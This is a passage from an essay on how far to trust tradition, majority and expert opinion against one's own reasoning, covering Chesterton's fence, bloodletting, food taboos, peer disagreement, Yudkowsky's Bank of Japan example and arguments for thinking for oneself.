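2. If a newcomer cannot see the reason, he has more likely missed it than discovered that there is none.
3. The reason may still hold, in which case removing the fence would do harm.
4. So nobody should remove a fence until he knows why it is there.

The first premise is true of fences, which somebody has to plan and build. It is less certain for customs, which can start by accident or grow out of a mistake. The investor Erik Torenberg makes a stronger claim in *Tradition is truer than truth*, that "Ineffective ideas don't last." If that were true, a custom's origin would not matter, but the history of medicine has many exceptions.

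The plausibility of the second premise depends on how hard the newcomer has looked. It is very plausible for someone who came across the fence this morning, but much less so once several people have investigated, asked the neighbours and found nothing.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. A Tukanoan woman could not have discovered the chemistry of cyanide, so under the rule she would rightly have kept the practice. But people would also have to keep customs with no function forever, since nobody can find a reason that doesn't exist. The rule also doesn't account for the burden of keeping a practice, which for the Tukanoans is a quarter of every woman's day. And knowing why somebody built a fence doesn't settle whether it is useful now, because the bull may have died, or the fence may have started to hold up the bank.

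The argument does support the milder advice to look for a reason before making a change and to start with changes that are easy to undo. A farmer, for example, can leave the gate open for a month. Such a trial works badly where damage develops slowly, and in those cases the third premise deserves the most weight.

### Harmful traditions, and Hoffman's reply

European doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years. Bleeding harmed most of them, but doctors could easily miss this. Suppose that 80% of fever patients recover without treatment and 75% recover if a doctor bleeds them. A doctor who bleeds everyone sees three in four patients recover and credits the bleeding. To detect the difference reliably, he would need to compare about 1,100 bled patients with 1,100 others, and few doctors left any patients unbled. The evidence turned clearly against the practice only in the nineteenth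 century, when doctors such as Pierre Louis in Paris began to count results in groups of patients.

Food taboos can also do lasting harm. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites studies from Asia and Africa in which pregnant women avoid milk, eggs, fruit and other nutritious foods, and links such taboos to undernutrition in mothers and babies. Among the Acholi of northern Uganda, a new wife traditionally spends about a year living with her mother-in-law and learning the family's rules. According to *The misbeliefs and food taboos during pregnancy and early infancy*, anyone who breaks the clan's taboos risks becoming an outcast. Fear of being cast out can keep people following a taboo whether or not it is useful.

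Some of these taboos may have a hidden use. *Food taboos during pregnancy*, a meta-analysis, suggests that many farming peoples restrict what pregnant women eat to avoid large babies and difficult births. That could have been a sensible trade where obstructed labour often killed women, but a bad one where a hospital can treat it. Anyone can defend any custom by imagining enough hidden benefits, though, so each proposed benefit needs its own evidence.

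Some readers of Henrich drew a broader lesson from manioc. *Tradition is smarter than you are* uses the example to argue that rational thought may not be the key to human survival. Hoffman's *Reason isn't magic* raises several objections to a version of this argument, which says that the Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the traditional processing and that Africans have suffered from cyanide poisoning ever since.

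- Nobody has shown that the change made people worse off overall, because it saved a great deal of work and the crop may have prevented famines.
- The story compares changing a practice with leaving it alone. The people involved were trying to get by, and were not testing what careful reasoning could do.
- It sets perhaps a day's untrained thought against centuries of trial and error.
- Its tellers chose an example in which the harm is unusually hard to see. A fair comparison would also count the deaths that reasoning has prevented, and the traditions that went wrong.

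The evidence from Zaire supports Hoffman's second point better than his own retelling does. People in Bandundu had a good traditional method and cut it short for money. His first point is fair as a question, though permanent paralysis is a serious harm to risk for the sake of saving labour. He is least convincing when he says that a day's reasoning would probably show which steps make the root palatable, since palatability is what would mislead Henrich's imaginary mother. But his objection to generalising from one case is sound. A tradition can be a better guide than an individual's judgment, as with manioc, or wrong for centuries, as with bloodletting, so we can't use either case to decide what to do about the next custom.

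### When survival is evidence

A practice's survival is evidence that it is useful only if a harmful practice would have been less likely to survive. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of keeping a useful practice. The table shows how much survival multiplies the odds that a practice is useful rather than harmful.

| Chance that a generation keeps a harmful practice | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
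|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 98% | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 70% | 5.7 | 32 | about 1,000 |

The age of a practice is evidence that it is useful only if people are more likely to drop harmful practices than useful ones. The stronger that tendency, the more age counts, and people can drop harmful practices most easily when they see the results. Hadza hunters see how their bows perform every day, so the design deserves a good deal of trust. Bloodletting also had a long history, but its results were so hard to judge that its age was very weak evidence that it helped.

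People also need an alternative to compare a custom with. When everybody follows the same rule, nobody finds out what happens without it. Religious food taboos can be especially hard to test, and *Food taboos* points out that believers may regard even asking the reasons for such a rule as blasphemy. A custom has passed a harder test if it survived among neighbours who did otherwise and people were free to switch. Researchers learned more by comparing Bandundu with Bas-Zaire than they could have learned from either region alone.

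A practice that passed the test in the past may also fail now, because copying loses its value when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who has learned a technique without the reasons for it can keep succeeding while the situation stays the same, but will often need those reasons to adapt it. The women of Bandundu knew how to make manioc safe for their own kitchens, but they could not tell from the old method how far they could shorten it for transport by lorry.

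Selection also favours practices that benefit the people who decide, even though those practices may harm others. No poisoning was reported among city buyers of briefly soaked roots, probably because much of the remaining cyanide escaped during transport and storage. The harm fell on village families who ate the same roots fresh, so the market did little to correct it. A taboo that older relatives enforce on pregnant women can last in the same way, in which case its survival is better evidence that it suits the relatives than that it is good for the women.

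How much evidence a person needs also depends on what she gives up by following the practice. The cook loses nothing by pouring away her bean water, so even a slight chance that the habit protects her family is reason enough to keep it. A rule that stops a pregnant woman from eating eggs needs much stronger evidence, which she can look for among women nearby who eat them.

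## Whether to give up your view when the majority or the experts disagree

A person who checks a claim may reach a conclusion and then discover that most people, or most experts, disagree. Since she has already done the checking, she now has to decide how much her own conclusion should count against theirs.

In experiments on advice, people usually give their own answer extra weight. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that they shouldn't. Lewis thinks that in nearly all cases a person's confidence in a claim should follow the balance of opinion among her epistemic peers and superiors, with her own conviction counting as one peer's. He calls this policy modesty. A weak version is hard to dispute. Someone who thinks the bin lorry comes on Thursday, but sees on Tuesday that all the neighbours have put their bins out, should at least wonder whether she has the wrong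 day. Lewis's version goes much further, because it applies even to someone who has studied the question and heard all the arguments.

### Why your own view might count as only one vote

In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about a particular one. Adam is still 80% confident that it is an oak, and Beatrice is only 40% confident. Oliver knows nothing about the tree but knows that the two are equally reliable, so he has no reason to favour either and should settle on 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because the right degree of confidence can't depend on which person one happens to be. Adam may think that Beatrice has missed the importance of the leaves, but she thinks he has exaggerated it, and neither mistake is more likely than the other.

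Adam could protest that he has seen the leaves and Oliver hasn't. Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already reflects his reading of the leaves, so if he adjusts for them again he counts his own reasons twice. Suppose Adam moves to 60%, then moves halfway back to 80% because he still finds the leaves convincing. That puts him at 70%, which gives his opinion three times the weight of Beatrice's.

Lewis also appeals to the way averaging cancels errors. If people's guesses scatter around the truth, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so the average of a hundred guesses is ten times as accurate as a single guess. Much of this gain disappears if people share even a few of their errors, but the average is still a large improvement for someone who would otherwise rely on her own guess.

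Averaging can go wrong when people have different evidence. Lewis borrows an example from Hal Finney, a software developer who favoured deferring to the majority on most questions. Two coins have landed out of sight. One person learns that the first is heads, another learns that the second is heads, and each reports a 50% chance that both are. If they average their answers, the result is still 50%. But either person would have reported zero after learning of a tail, so each can be certain from the other's answer that both coins are heads.

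Adam and Beatrice would face a milder version of this problem if they had examined different parts of the tree. If each started from even odds, Adam's evidence favours an oak by 4 to 1, and Beatrice's counts against it by 3 to 2. The combined odds are 8 to 3 in favour, or 73%, rather than the 60% they would get by splitting the difference. Lewis accepts that splitting the difference is only an approximation. This barely weakens his main claim, since the better calculation also treats both people equally.

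Experts' views deserve more than an equal share of the weight. When people's errors are unrelated, the best method weights each person's estimate in inverse proportion to the square of their typical error. Someone whose errors are half the size of yours then deserves four times your weight, and someone whose errors are a tenth the size deserves a hundred times. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock, since anyone who has read the clock learns practically nothing more from the sundial.

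Lewis advises finding the group best placed to answer a question and believing what its members agree on. If they are divided, he advises having little confidence in any answer. For example, introductory economics courses teach that employers will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less to them than the legal minimum, which seems to be a decisive argument against minimum wages. But a poll of 38 American economic experts found them fairly evenly split on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers. Economists all know the textbook argument, so a student who finds it conclusive is probably unaware of something they know. If she has evidence the experts haven't seen, Lewis says she should estimate how much it would change their views and then, ideally, show it to them and find out.

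### Equal weight between peers

Philosophers call the rule for Adam and Beatrice the equal weight view. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, supports a very close view with the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records work out in their heads what each diner owes. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither is tired, and neither feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. He also thinks two equally successful weather forecasters who put the chance of rain at 55% and 45% should move towards each other's estimates, even though forecasting takes judgement as well as arithmetic.

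Christensen uses an example of two doctors to argue against keeping your confidence unchanged while granting that an opposing view is just as reasonable. Both doctors have studied the same patient. One is 65% confident in a simple diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, while the other is 65% confident in a rival diagnosis that fits the data slightly better. The first doctor can hardly tell his colleague that her opinion has as much support as his, but that he will prescribe the painful treatment because his opinion is his own. He must either think that she has weighed the evidence badly or become less confident himself.

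The philosopher Adam Elga defends equal weight by asking what would happen over many disagreements. Suppose you and a friend seem equally good at judging close horse races, and you decide to be 70% confident in your own verdict whenever you disagree. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times, so you would be almost certain that you were the better judge. But you would have reached that conclusion without learning who won any of the races, simply by assuming each time that you were more likely to be right.

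Recent defenders still rely on similar cases. Justin (2025), in *More hope for conciliationism*, describes two copy-editors with similar records who follow a strict style guide, which usually allows only one correct version of a text. In all these examples, people know one another's records and can tell who is a peer without first settling the dispute. These conditions seldom hold in arguments about politics or economics.

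### Whether the original evidence still counts

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, argues that equal weight ignores the evidence people started with. Suppose you and I have the same evidence, and it makes some hypothesis 20% likely. You read it correctly, and I carelessly conclude 80%. Under equal weight we should both move to 50%, so you have to move as far as I do, although only I made a mistake. In another of his examples, the evidence supports 30%, but one person says 70% and the other says 90%. Equal weight makes 80% the reasonable opinion simply because both people misread the evidence in the same direction.

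The problem seems to get worse with only one person. If the opinions of four peers, or of two, completely determine what it is reasonable to believe, it is hard to see why the opinion of one wouldn't. Someone who had just formed a belief would then be justified in it because she held it, however badly she had reasoned.

Kelly compares another person's opinion to litmus paper. Litmus paper turning red is evidence of acid because it usually turns red in acid, and a good forecaster's opinion that it will rain is evidence of rain because it usually rains when she expects it to. Both are evidence about the world, so he sees no reason to discard all the other evidence once opinions come in. On his "total evidence view", both the original evidence and people's opinions count, and how much each counts varies from case to case.

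Kelly thinks people should give some weight to their peers' views. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one at a time, so that they don't influence one another. Each studies it and wrongly judges it unsound. Kelly thinks she should lose some confidence after the first rejection and much more after the whole profession has rejected it.

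A numerical example shows where he disagrees with the equal weight view. Suppose each colleague judges proofs correctly nine times in ten, so each rejection divides the odds that the proof is correct by nine. The mathematician might start out 99.9% confident because she has grasped the proof itself, or 90% confident because she is no more reliable than her colleagues.

| Colleagues who reject the proof | Her confidence if she starts at 99.9% | Her confidence if she starts at 90% |
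|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 | 99.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 92.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 58% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 13% | 0.1% |

Equal weight corresponds to the 90% column, where one rejection cancels out her own opinion. Kelly thinks she can be entitled to start higher, because a real proof that she correctly recognises is far stronger evidence than her general record. A critic will object that people who have only imagined a proof feel just as certain. Kelly grants that the two cases may feel the same but denies that the beliefs are therefore equally justified.

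He may be right about what justifies her, but this doesn't help her much to find out which kind of mathematician she is. She would do better to ask her colleagues which step fails. If none of them can say, their rejections are weaker evidence than assumed in the table. With enough independent rejections, her starting point hardly matters, and Kelly accepts that a large number of independent peers can outweigh almost any argument.

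The two views also agree about extreme mistakes. If your friend says that each diner owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can dismiss the answer. Kelly would say that the evidence of the bill outweighs your friend's opinion. Elga would say that, before doing the sum, you already expected to be right if your friend's answer looked absurd to you. Kelly also accepts that two people who disagree about which horse won a close race should suspend judgement, because each can rely only on how the finish looked. The two views therefore differ mainly on cases where people have arguments they can recheck.

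Kelly adds that a large, evenly divided crowd may be a weaker reason for suspending judgement than it seems. He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford nearly all accepted a distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that do not, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen could not believe this was a coincidence. If students on both sides took their view from their teachers, the number of people on each side tells us little more than what the teachers thought.

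### Letting an authority replace your reasons

Lewis gives a layperson one vote, even if experts have far more, but the philosopher Linda Zagzebski would give the layperson none. In *Epistemic Authority*, she adapts Joseph Raz's theory of political authority and argues that an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons" instead of being added to them. On her view, if the authority had believed the opposite, a layperson would have had reason to believe that instead.

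Suppose a doctor answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time and a patient 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree 32% of the time, and the doctor will be right in 89% of those disagreements. Unless the patient can tell which cases are the exceptions, this is a good argument for acting on the doctor's answer.

A doctor's greater reliability is a poor argument for discarding the patient's own reasons. The doctor's answer is 98% likely to be right when the two agree and 89% likely when they disagree. A patient who replaces her reasons with the doctor's will be 95% confident in both cases, and may not see that disagreement makes a second opinion more worthwhile. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) also argues that replacing one's own reasons gives especially bad results when a person already agrees with the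 authority.

In *To preempt or not to preempt* (2016), Jennifer Lackey argues against any general policy, and says people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always let them replace their own. She also worries about predatory experts, who exploit the people who trust them. Someone who has put aside all her own reasons seems to have no basis for resisting such an expert.

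Augusto Kern Hexsel defends a narrower version of replacement, which lets people disagree with an authority in limited cases, and argues that it does not leave them vulnerable to predators. One possible defence is that people can keep their reasons for or against trusting the authority while giving up their reasons about the question itself. If a doctor who has always given sensible advice suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating her as an authority. Elga similarly says that he would believe a weather forecaster who was confident of snow, but would conclude that she had gone mad if she were confident that it would rain aubergines.

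These examples support Lackey's view, though. The patient knows that something is wrong only because she has her own idea of a reasonable dose. If the doctor's belief had really replaced her other reasons about dosage, 4,000 pills would seem no stranger to her than two. It makes more sense to say that her own reasons count for little when the advice is ordinary and for more as it becomes more bizarre.

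### Deciding who counts as a peer

A person has to judge how reliable others are before deferring to them, and this can be hard to do without judging the disputed question. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also argued about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions, so even if she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too. She doesn't consider Beth a peer on this subject, so the equal weight view does not require her to move her opinion halfway toward Beth's.

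Elga uses the example of Ann and Beth to answer the objection that giving peers' opinions equal weight would make people give up all their controversial convictions. But Beth can dismiss Ann the same way Ann dismisses her, and both may end up counting as peers mainly the people who already agree with them. Elga replies that members of the same political or philosophical camp still disagree about many things, so his view would often require people to adjust their opinions more than they do now. He thinks that if Ann tried to be fairer by also setting aside her views on all the related questions, she would no longer have a definite opinion about how reliable Beth is.

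*What does determining that a disagreement is not a 'peer disagreement' mean?* sides with Elga against Christensen and argues that nobody can assess who is a peer from an impartial position. If so, the same disagreement can give one person a strong reason to reconsider and another hardly any, depending on what else they believe.

Lewis has the same difficulty when he looks for the right experts. If someone had asked in the early 1940s whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were coming soon, most explosives experts would have said no, but physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Most people believe in God and most philosophers do not, but most philosophers of religion do, perhaps because believers are more likely to choose that field. Lewis admits that deciding which experts to trust in such cases starts to look like judging the question for oneself.

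Lewis suggests looking for indirect evidence, such as whether experts in one group change their minds after talking to the other, or what a third party with access to both groups decided. The American and German governments, for example, acted as if the physicists were right. An outsider can also work out independently which considerations matter to a question, then defer to the relevant experts on each. If every method fails, Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer.

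A person who gives her own conclusion only one vote still uses her own judgement to decide who gets the others, which is a serious limit on strong modesty. The problem is smallest when every plausible group of experts gives the same answer, because then it makes no difference which group she chooses.

### Applying the rule to itself

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many philosophers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who believes it must become less confident in it. Lewis concedes that his own position is even more awkward, since only a minority of epistemologists hold views like his. A consistently modest person would apparently have to defer to the majority and stop being modest. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen said that he was significantly less confident in his view than he would be if all excellent epistemologists accepted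 it. He joked that he was probably still a little more confident than the view allowed.

Lewis offers several incomplete replies. His opponents may mean only that people are entitled to keep their views, not that doing so will make them more accurate. Other theories also run into trouble when applied to themselves, including theories about how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is right. Modesty could also be true even if modest people should doubt it. Lewis ends up asking people to be modest about everything except modesty, an exception he admits is inelegant.

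The objection makes it hard to hold the rule both confidently and without exceptions, but it is much weaker evidence that the rule gives bad advice in other cases. The two friends at the restaurant have equally good records whatever epistemologists think, and neither has more reason to trust $43 than $45.

### Whether an institution has reason to get things right

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects modesty as a general policy. He would instead ask whether the members of a particular institution gain anything by being right, and whether an outsider who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it.

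For large, heavily traded companies on the stock market, the answer to both questions is yes. Investment firms pay people with physics doctorates millions of dollars, and more if they beat the market, and the firms soon find out who has succeeded. Anyone who finds a systematic error in prices can make a fortune by trading on it, and the trading corrects the error. Yudkowsky therefore accepts the market's short-term prices for such shares relative to one another. He compares an apparent bargain there to a $20 bill that has been on the floor of New York's Grand Central Station for hours, which is probably fake or glued down, though a bill on a quiet street might well be real.

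Yudkowsky contrasts this with the Bank of Japan, which he thought was doing enormous damage to Japan's economy by creating too little money. A friend asked how he could know this with no expertise in economics. Yudkowsky answered roughly as follows.

1. Only the bank controls Japan's money supply, so nobody else can step in and correct its policy.
2. Its governors receive no bonus if the economy grows faster.
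3. An investor who recognises the mistake can't make money from it, because other investors also know about the policy and share prices already reflect it.
4. A serious mistake could therefore last for years, even with trillions of dollars at stake.

This does not show that the bank was wrong. Yudkowsky says he would not have been surprised to find it competent either. He believed it was wrong because he followed economist bloggers, especially Scott Sumner, who he thought had made correct predictions before and whose reasoning seemed sound.

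Poor incentives are a reason to trust the bank less, but they don't make an outsider more reliable. Lewis asks anyone who dismisses a group of experts, "How are you better?" If bad incentives reduced the bank's accuracy on some yes-or-no question to 60%, a reader who was right 55% of the time should still follow the bank. To do better, he would have to pick the right critics, which takes the kind of evidence about experts that Goldman examined. Nobel laureates had also criticised Japan's policy, as had Ben Bernanke, who later ran the American central bank. Yudkowsky was therefore choosing between groups of experts, which a modest person sometimes has to do as well.

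His other main example is his wife's severe seasonal depression. A standard lightbox did not relieve it, but a stay in sunny Chile did. He reasoned that she needed more light and put up 130 LED bulbs for about $600, although he could find no published study of the idea. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

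The example supports testing a promising idea more than overruling experts. One person's recovery is weak evidence that the treatment works in general, and Yudkowsky says he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably. But he didn't need to know more than doctors to justify a fairly inexpensive trial whose result his wife could notice. Lewis also accepts that people are often the best judges of what works for them.

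### Checking the Bank of Japan example

In 2013 the Bank of Japan's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. According to Yudkowsky, real GDP (total output adjusted for inflation) immediately grew by 2.3% after a downward trend. He took this as confirmation that a lack of money had kept Japan's economy producing far less than it could.

Matthew Barnett, in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023), compared this story with official figures. (He is not the Barnett who discussed the copied exam answers.)

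| Yudkowsky's account | What Matthew Barnett found |
|---|---|
| Real GDP was falling before the change | It had not been falling, apart from the drop in the Great Recession |
| It then grew by 2.3% | It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, with no clear change in the trend |
| A later article confirms the recovery | The article gives no figures for real GDP and mainly discusses unemployment, where he could see little effect |

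He also found that the bank did not achieve lasting inflation near its 2% target, at least until 2022. Prices rose briefly in April 2014, almost certainly because of a sales tax increase.

The correction removes the evidence that events had proved Yudkowsky right. It also makes it much harder to believe that the old policy was costing Japan trillions of dollars, since ending so large a mistake should have made a visible difference. It weakens the book's case that a well-read amateur can confidently know better than the professionals, because this was one of its two main examples. Yudkowsky misread the result, and perhaps also the size of the original problem. People who keep score of their own disagreements with experts can misread results too, so their record may look better to them than it is.

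The correction does not show that the bank's old policy was sound. Matthew Barnett does not strongly disagree with Sumner's general views, and he does not say that creating more money was a mistake. Nobody can see how Japan would have done without the change. Sumner responded that the figure of trillions seemed too high, but that there was substantial evidence that the policy had helped for a time. He pointed to rising share prices and low unemployment, and noted that Japan's working-age population was growing much more slowly, which would have held back economic growth anyway. If the bank did less than its critics wanted, as the low inflation may suggest, then the 2013 change is weak evidence both for and against their advice.

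The argument about incentives also still holds, because it explains how a central bank could persist in a mistake whether or not this bank was making one. But this bank's case no longer looks like a dramatic confirmation of it.

Even a clear success would have been weak evidence of Yudkowsky's judgement on other subjects. He concedes that governments are most likely to try the ideas of his that respected experts already support. One reader of the chapter imagined somebody who makes 50 policy proposals, ten of which the government adopts. If eight of those ten work well, the record looks excellent, even if 30 of the 50 proposals were so foolish that any expert would have rejected them.

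### When the shared view is false or out of date

Lewis's argument works best when people honestly report what they think. Jessica Taylor, responding to Yudkowsky's chapter, asked what happens to a group when some people lie. She had once found modesty appealing because members of a well-coordinated group could settle on a shared view and, by deferring to it, be right more often on average. A shared view also helps people act together. If everyone accepts a court's verdict, for example, they can punish anyone who defies it. But she thought the threat of punishment also explained some of modesty's appeal, since people who repeat the accepted view run little risk, whether or not it is true.

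Deference makes a group easier to deceive. Suppose a false story has a 30% chance of fooling any one person. If nine people judge it independently, it will fool a majority of them only about 10% of the time. If eight of them defer to the ninth, it will fool all nine 30% of the time, and the liar has to convince only one of them.

Taylor's other objection is that a shared view leaves out things that only a few people have seen. If you see Bob steal your wallet, you have much better evidence than anyone you tell, because they have to consider that you might be lying. A court may later combine your testimony with other people's, but until then it makes sense to watch your belongings more closely around Bob. Taylor gives the more serious example of Syrians deciding whether to flee the war. They had to rely on what they saw, and on people and local media they trusted.

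A person can respect the shared view and still act against it. Suppose the authorities say a river will not flood tonight, and such assurances are right 95% of the time. A resident then finds water coming up through her cellar floor. This happens before half of all floods but on only 1% of other nights, so the probability of a flood rises from 5% to about 72%. She should leave, even if she can't persuade her neighbours.

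Lewis's advice about private evidence would lead to the same decision, as long as the authorities would change their minds if they knew about her cellar. The advice helps her less if the authorities are lying, because what they say they would conclude is then no guide to the truth. Taylor recommends that people share information as widely as possible so that others can build on it, but use what they have seen themselves when deciding how to act.

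Her argument is much stronger for observations than for clever reasoning. The authorities have not seen the water in the cellar. But the Bank of Japan's economists could read the same blogs as Yudkowsky, so a reader convinced by the bloggers' arguments had no evidence that the bank lacked.

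## Why think for yourself when someone else knows better

On most questions that interest a person, she has no private evidence like the water in the cellar, and someone else has studied the matter for longer. If she only wants to believe what is true, it seems she should ask them instead of thinking about the question herself. Yet something seems wrong with a person who does this all her life, even if she does it out of love for the truth and not laziness. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Jonathan Matheson set out this puzzle and looked for what such a person would be missing.

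### Matheson's puzzle

In one of Matheson's examples, Stan hears a surprising fact about the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky on the radio. Gretzky made so many assists that he would still be his league's all-time leader on points if he had never scored any of his record 894 goals. Stan could check this by going through the records of every game Gretzky and his rivals played, but he would waste a lot of time, and a counting mistake might lead him to reject a true claim.

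Matheson sets aside cases where there are no experts, or where a person can't identify them or has no time to ask them. In the remaining cases, she can adopt the experts' answer if they agree. If they are deeply divided, he thinks she should hold no view, because a beginner is unlikely to settle what they could not. Either way, her own thinking seems to add nothing. He compares her to an amateur baker who wants a perfect dessert. If Martha Stewart, the American cookery writer, has offered to make it, the amateur will mostly get in the way by joining in.

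Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Hardwig thought laypeople should not make up their own minds when they can consult experts, and Thomas Grundmann argues in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021) that they should typically defer without using any of their own reasons. Others have looked for something valuable that a person would lose by always deferring.

### What the thinker might gain

Matheson's main answer is that thinking for yourself can give you understanding. Dana, a logic student, knows from her professor that "not both A and B" means the same as "either not A or not B", but she can't see why until she works it out herself. She already had a true belief and good grounds for it, so the gain is understanding why it is true. Matheson quotes Linda Zagzebski's view that "we can only get understanding on our own."

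Knowing the reasons for a belief can also help when new evidence arrives. Suppose Bill believes on good authority that butter is healthier than margarine, and then hears that certain studies were badly flawed. Unless he knows whether his source relied on those studies, he can't tell whether to change his mind.

Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, doubts that laypeople often get this second benefit. He imagines two people who accept that humans are dangerously changing the climate, one because of her own research and the other because an expert told her. Both then hear that natural sources emit far more carbon dioxide than people do. The researcher is better off only if she has met this argument before, remembers a good reply and trusts it. The one who relied on the expert can dismiss the argument, because climate scientists have surely considered it. Levy is probably right about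 old arguments like this one. Bill's case is different because he has heard about a newly discovered fault that his source may not have known about, although he could ask his source again.

Matheson thinks that even failed attempts can be useful. Carl reads about climate change but doesn't know enough statistics to see how the data support the scientists' conclusion. Pam spends a summer studying what makes someone the same person over time, a question that still divides philosophers. Carl still believes the scientists and Pam has no answer she is entitled to believe, but both now know the main positions and arguments. They may also happen to answer some other question, or learn humility. But they will learn humility only if they notice that they failed, and the experiments on the beginner's bubble suggest that many beginners don't. Matheson concedes that a run of successes could make a person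 arrogant.

### Dellsén's objections

Finnur Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, argues that the desire to understand something does not explain why we should think for ourselves when someone else knows better. Thinking for oneself, in his sense, means critically evaluating whether a claim is true and making up one's mind on that basis. To understand why COVID-19 spread so fast in the spring of 2020, for example, a student has to see how the rate of spread depends on the numbers of people who are infected, have recovered or can still catch the disease. A teacher can show her how to derive the rate from those numbers, and she can follow every step without asking whether the teacher is right. She then understands why the disease spread so fast, even though she defers to the teacher on all the facts.

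This is convincing about epidemics but less convincing about logic, because Dana can hardly understand why the rule holds without seeing for herself that it does. On most other subjects, people can learn an expert's reasons without judging them. Bill needs to know what evidence his source had, but he doesn't need to evaluate it himself. Matheson could accept much of this, because he objects only to "mere" deference, in which a person accepts the answer without ever looking at the reasons. He would let the amateur try the recipe to learn from it, but he would serve Martha Stewart's dessert.

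Dellsén also rejects the idea that people should think for themselves to practise reasoning. A philosophy student might work on ethics to get better at metaphysics, but that doesn't explain why she should be good at metaphysics when somebody else is better. This objection doesn't address the cases that Matheson set aside. People sometimes have to decide before they can ask anyone, or cannot find out who the experts are, and they will decide better if they have had some practice. That is a reason to teach people to reason, but not a reason for them to work out any particular answer they could easily look up.

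Another answer comes from John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech. If people think for themselves, they will disagree, and disagreement will push them to find more evidence, so everyone will end up closer to the truth. Dellsén replies that independent thinking doesn't always produce disagreement. If half of a community follows one authority and half follows a rival, the community is as divided as it could be, even though only the two authorities have thought about the question themselves. If the followers examined it too, many of them might agree.

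Disagreement doesn't always help either. In late nineteenth-century Germany, the followers of Hermann von Helmholtz and Ewald Hering argued about whether people learn to see space or are born able to. The dispute dominated German research on vision until well into the 1920s. Neither side took proposed compromises seriously, and the dispute faded only when Hering and his keenest supporters reached the end of their careers. Dellsén admits that nobody can be sure how the field would have developed without the dispute, and that disagreement has helped scientists in other cases. He rejects Mill's answer because it does not hold in general. That is a strict test, since a reason to think for yourself can be good without applying every time.

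### What experts owe to other people

Dellsén's own answer is that thinking for yourself benefits other people. He imagines that a few powerful scientists first proposed that humans are warming the planet, and that all other climate scientists took their word for it. The 97% agreement among climate scientists would then add nothing to the opinion of the original few, just as the agreement of a guru's followers adds nothing to the guru's opinion. In fact, he argues, thousands of scientists have assessed the question themselves, often from different kinds of evidence, and they would be unlikely to have all reached the same conclusion if it were false.

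Laypeople, governments and experts in other fields all rely on this sort of agreement. A theorist who studies cosmic rays takes her observations from astronomers, her facts about particles from particle physicists and many of her theorems from mathematicians. If one of those particle physicists defers to an equally good colleague, he is as likely to be right as if he had done the work himself, and he saves time. But the theorist is worse off, because she thinks she has two independent opinions when she has one. The physicist who defers is free-riding on his colleague's work, as the copiers in the fishing fleet did on the searchers'.

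An expert who ignores a colleague she has every reason to trust seems irrational. Zagzebski argues that anyone who trusts herself because she is careful and able must, to be consistent, trust others who are equally careful and able. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, grants this for the sake of argument and avoids the conflict by using L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. To believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true. To accept it is to have a policy of treating it as given in a particular context, and people can choose to do that in one context and not in another. "Expert acceptance" is what a person treats as given when she speaks as an individual expert in her field.

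Dellsén gives the example of a doctor asked for a second opinion. Suppose the first doctor, who is usually right, has diagnosed an ulcer, but the symptoms and test results by themselves suggest gallstones to the second. Her all-things-considered belief, which takes her colleague's diagnosis into account, may be that an ulcer is more likely. Her second opinion should still be that the tests point to gallstones. This is her own impression, meaning how the case looks to her before she considers what anyone else thinks. She isn't deceiving the patient, who asked for that impression. Jurors do something similar when they leave hearsay out of their verdict, even if it affects what they privately believe.

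The doctor can still consult her colleague. She judges for herself if he shows her something in the scan and she sees it too, but not if she takes his word for it. Independence in this sense comes in degrees, and Dellsén claims only that more of it is always worth something. Other considerations, such as the need to agree quickly, may matter more.

### The proof and Wright's objection

Dellsén supports his answer with a proof about two groups of experts, each of which unanimously accepts some claim. He measures how dependent a group is by

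(chance that all the members accept the claim)/(product of each member's own chance of accepting it)

This equals 1 if the members' verdicts are unrelated and is higher if the members tend to accept the same claims. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Each expert in one group has a counterpart in the other who is equally likely to accept the claim.
2. If the claim is true, both groups are equally likely to accept it unanimously.
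3. One group is more dependent, so by step 1 it is more often unanimous overall.
4. By step 2, its extra unanimity must come from cases in which the claim is false.
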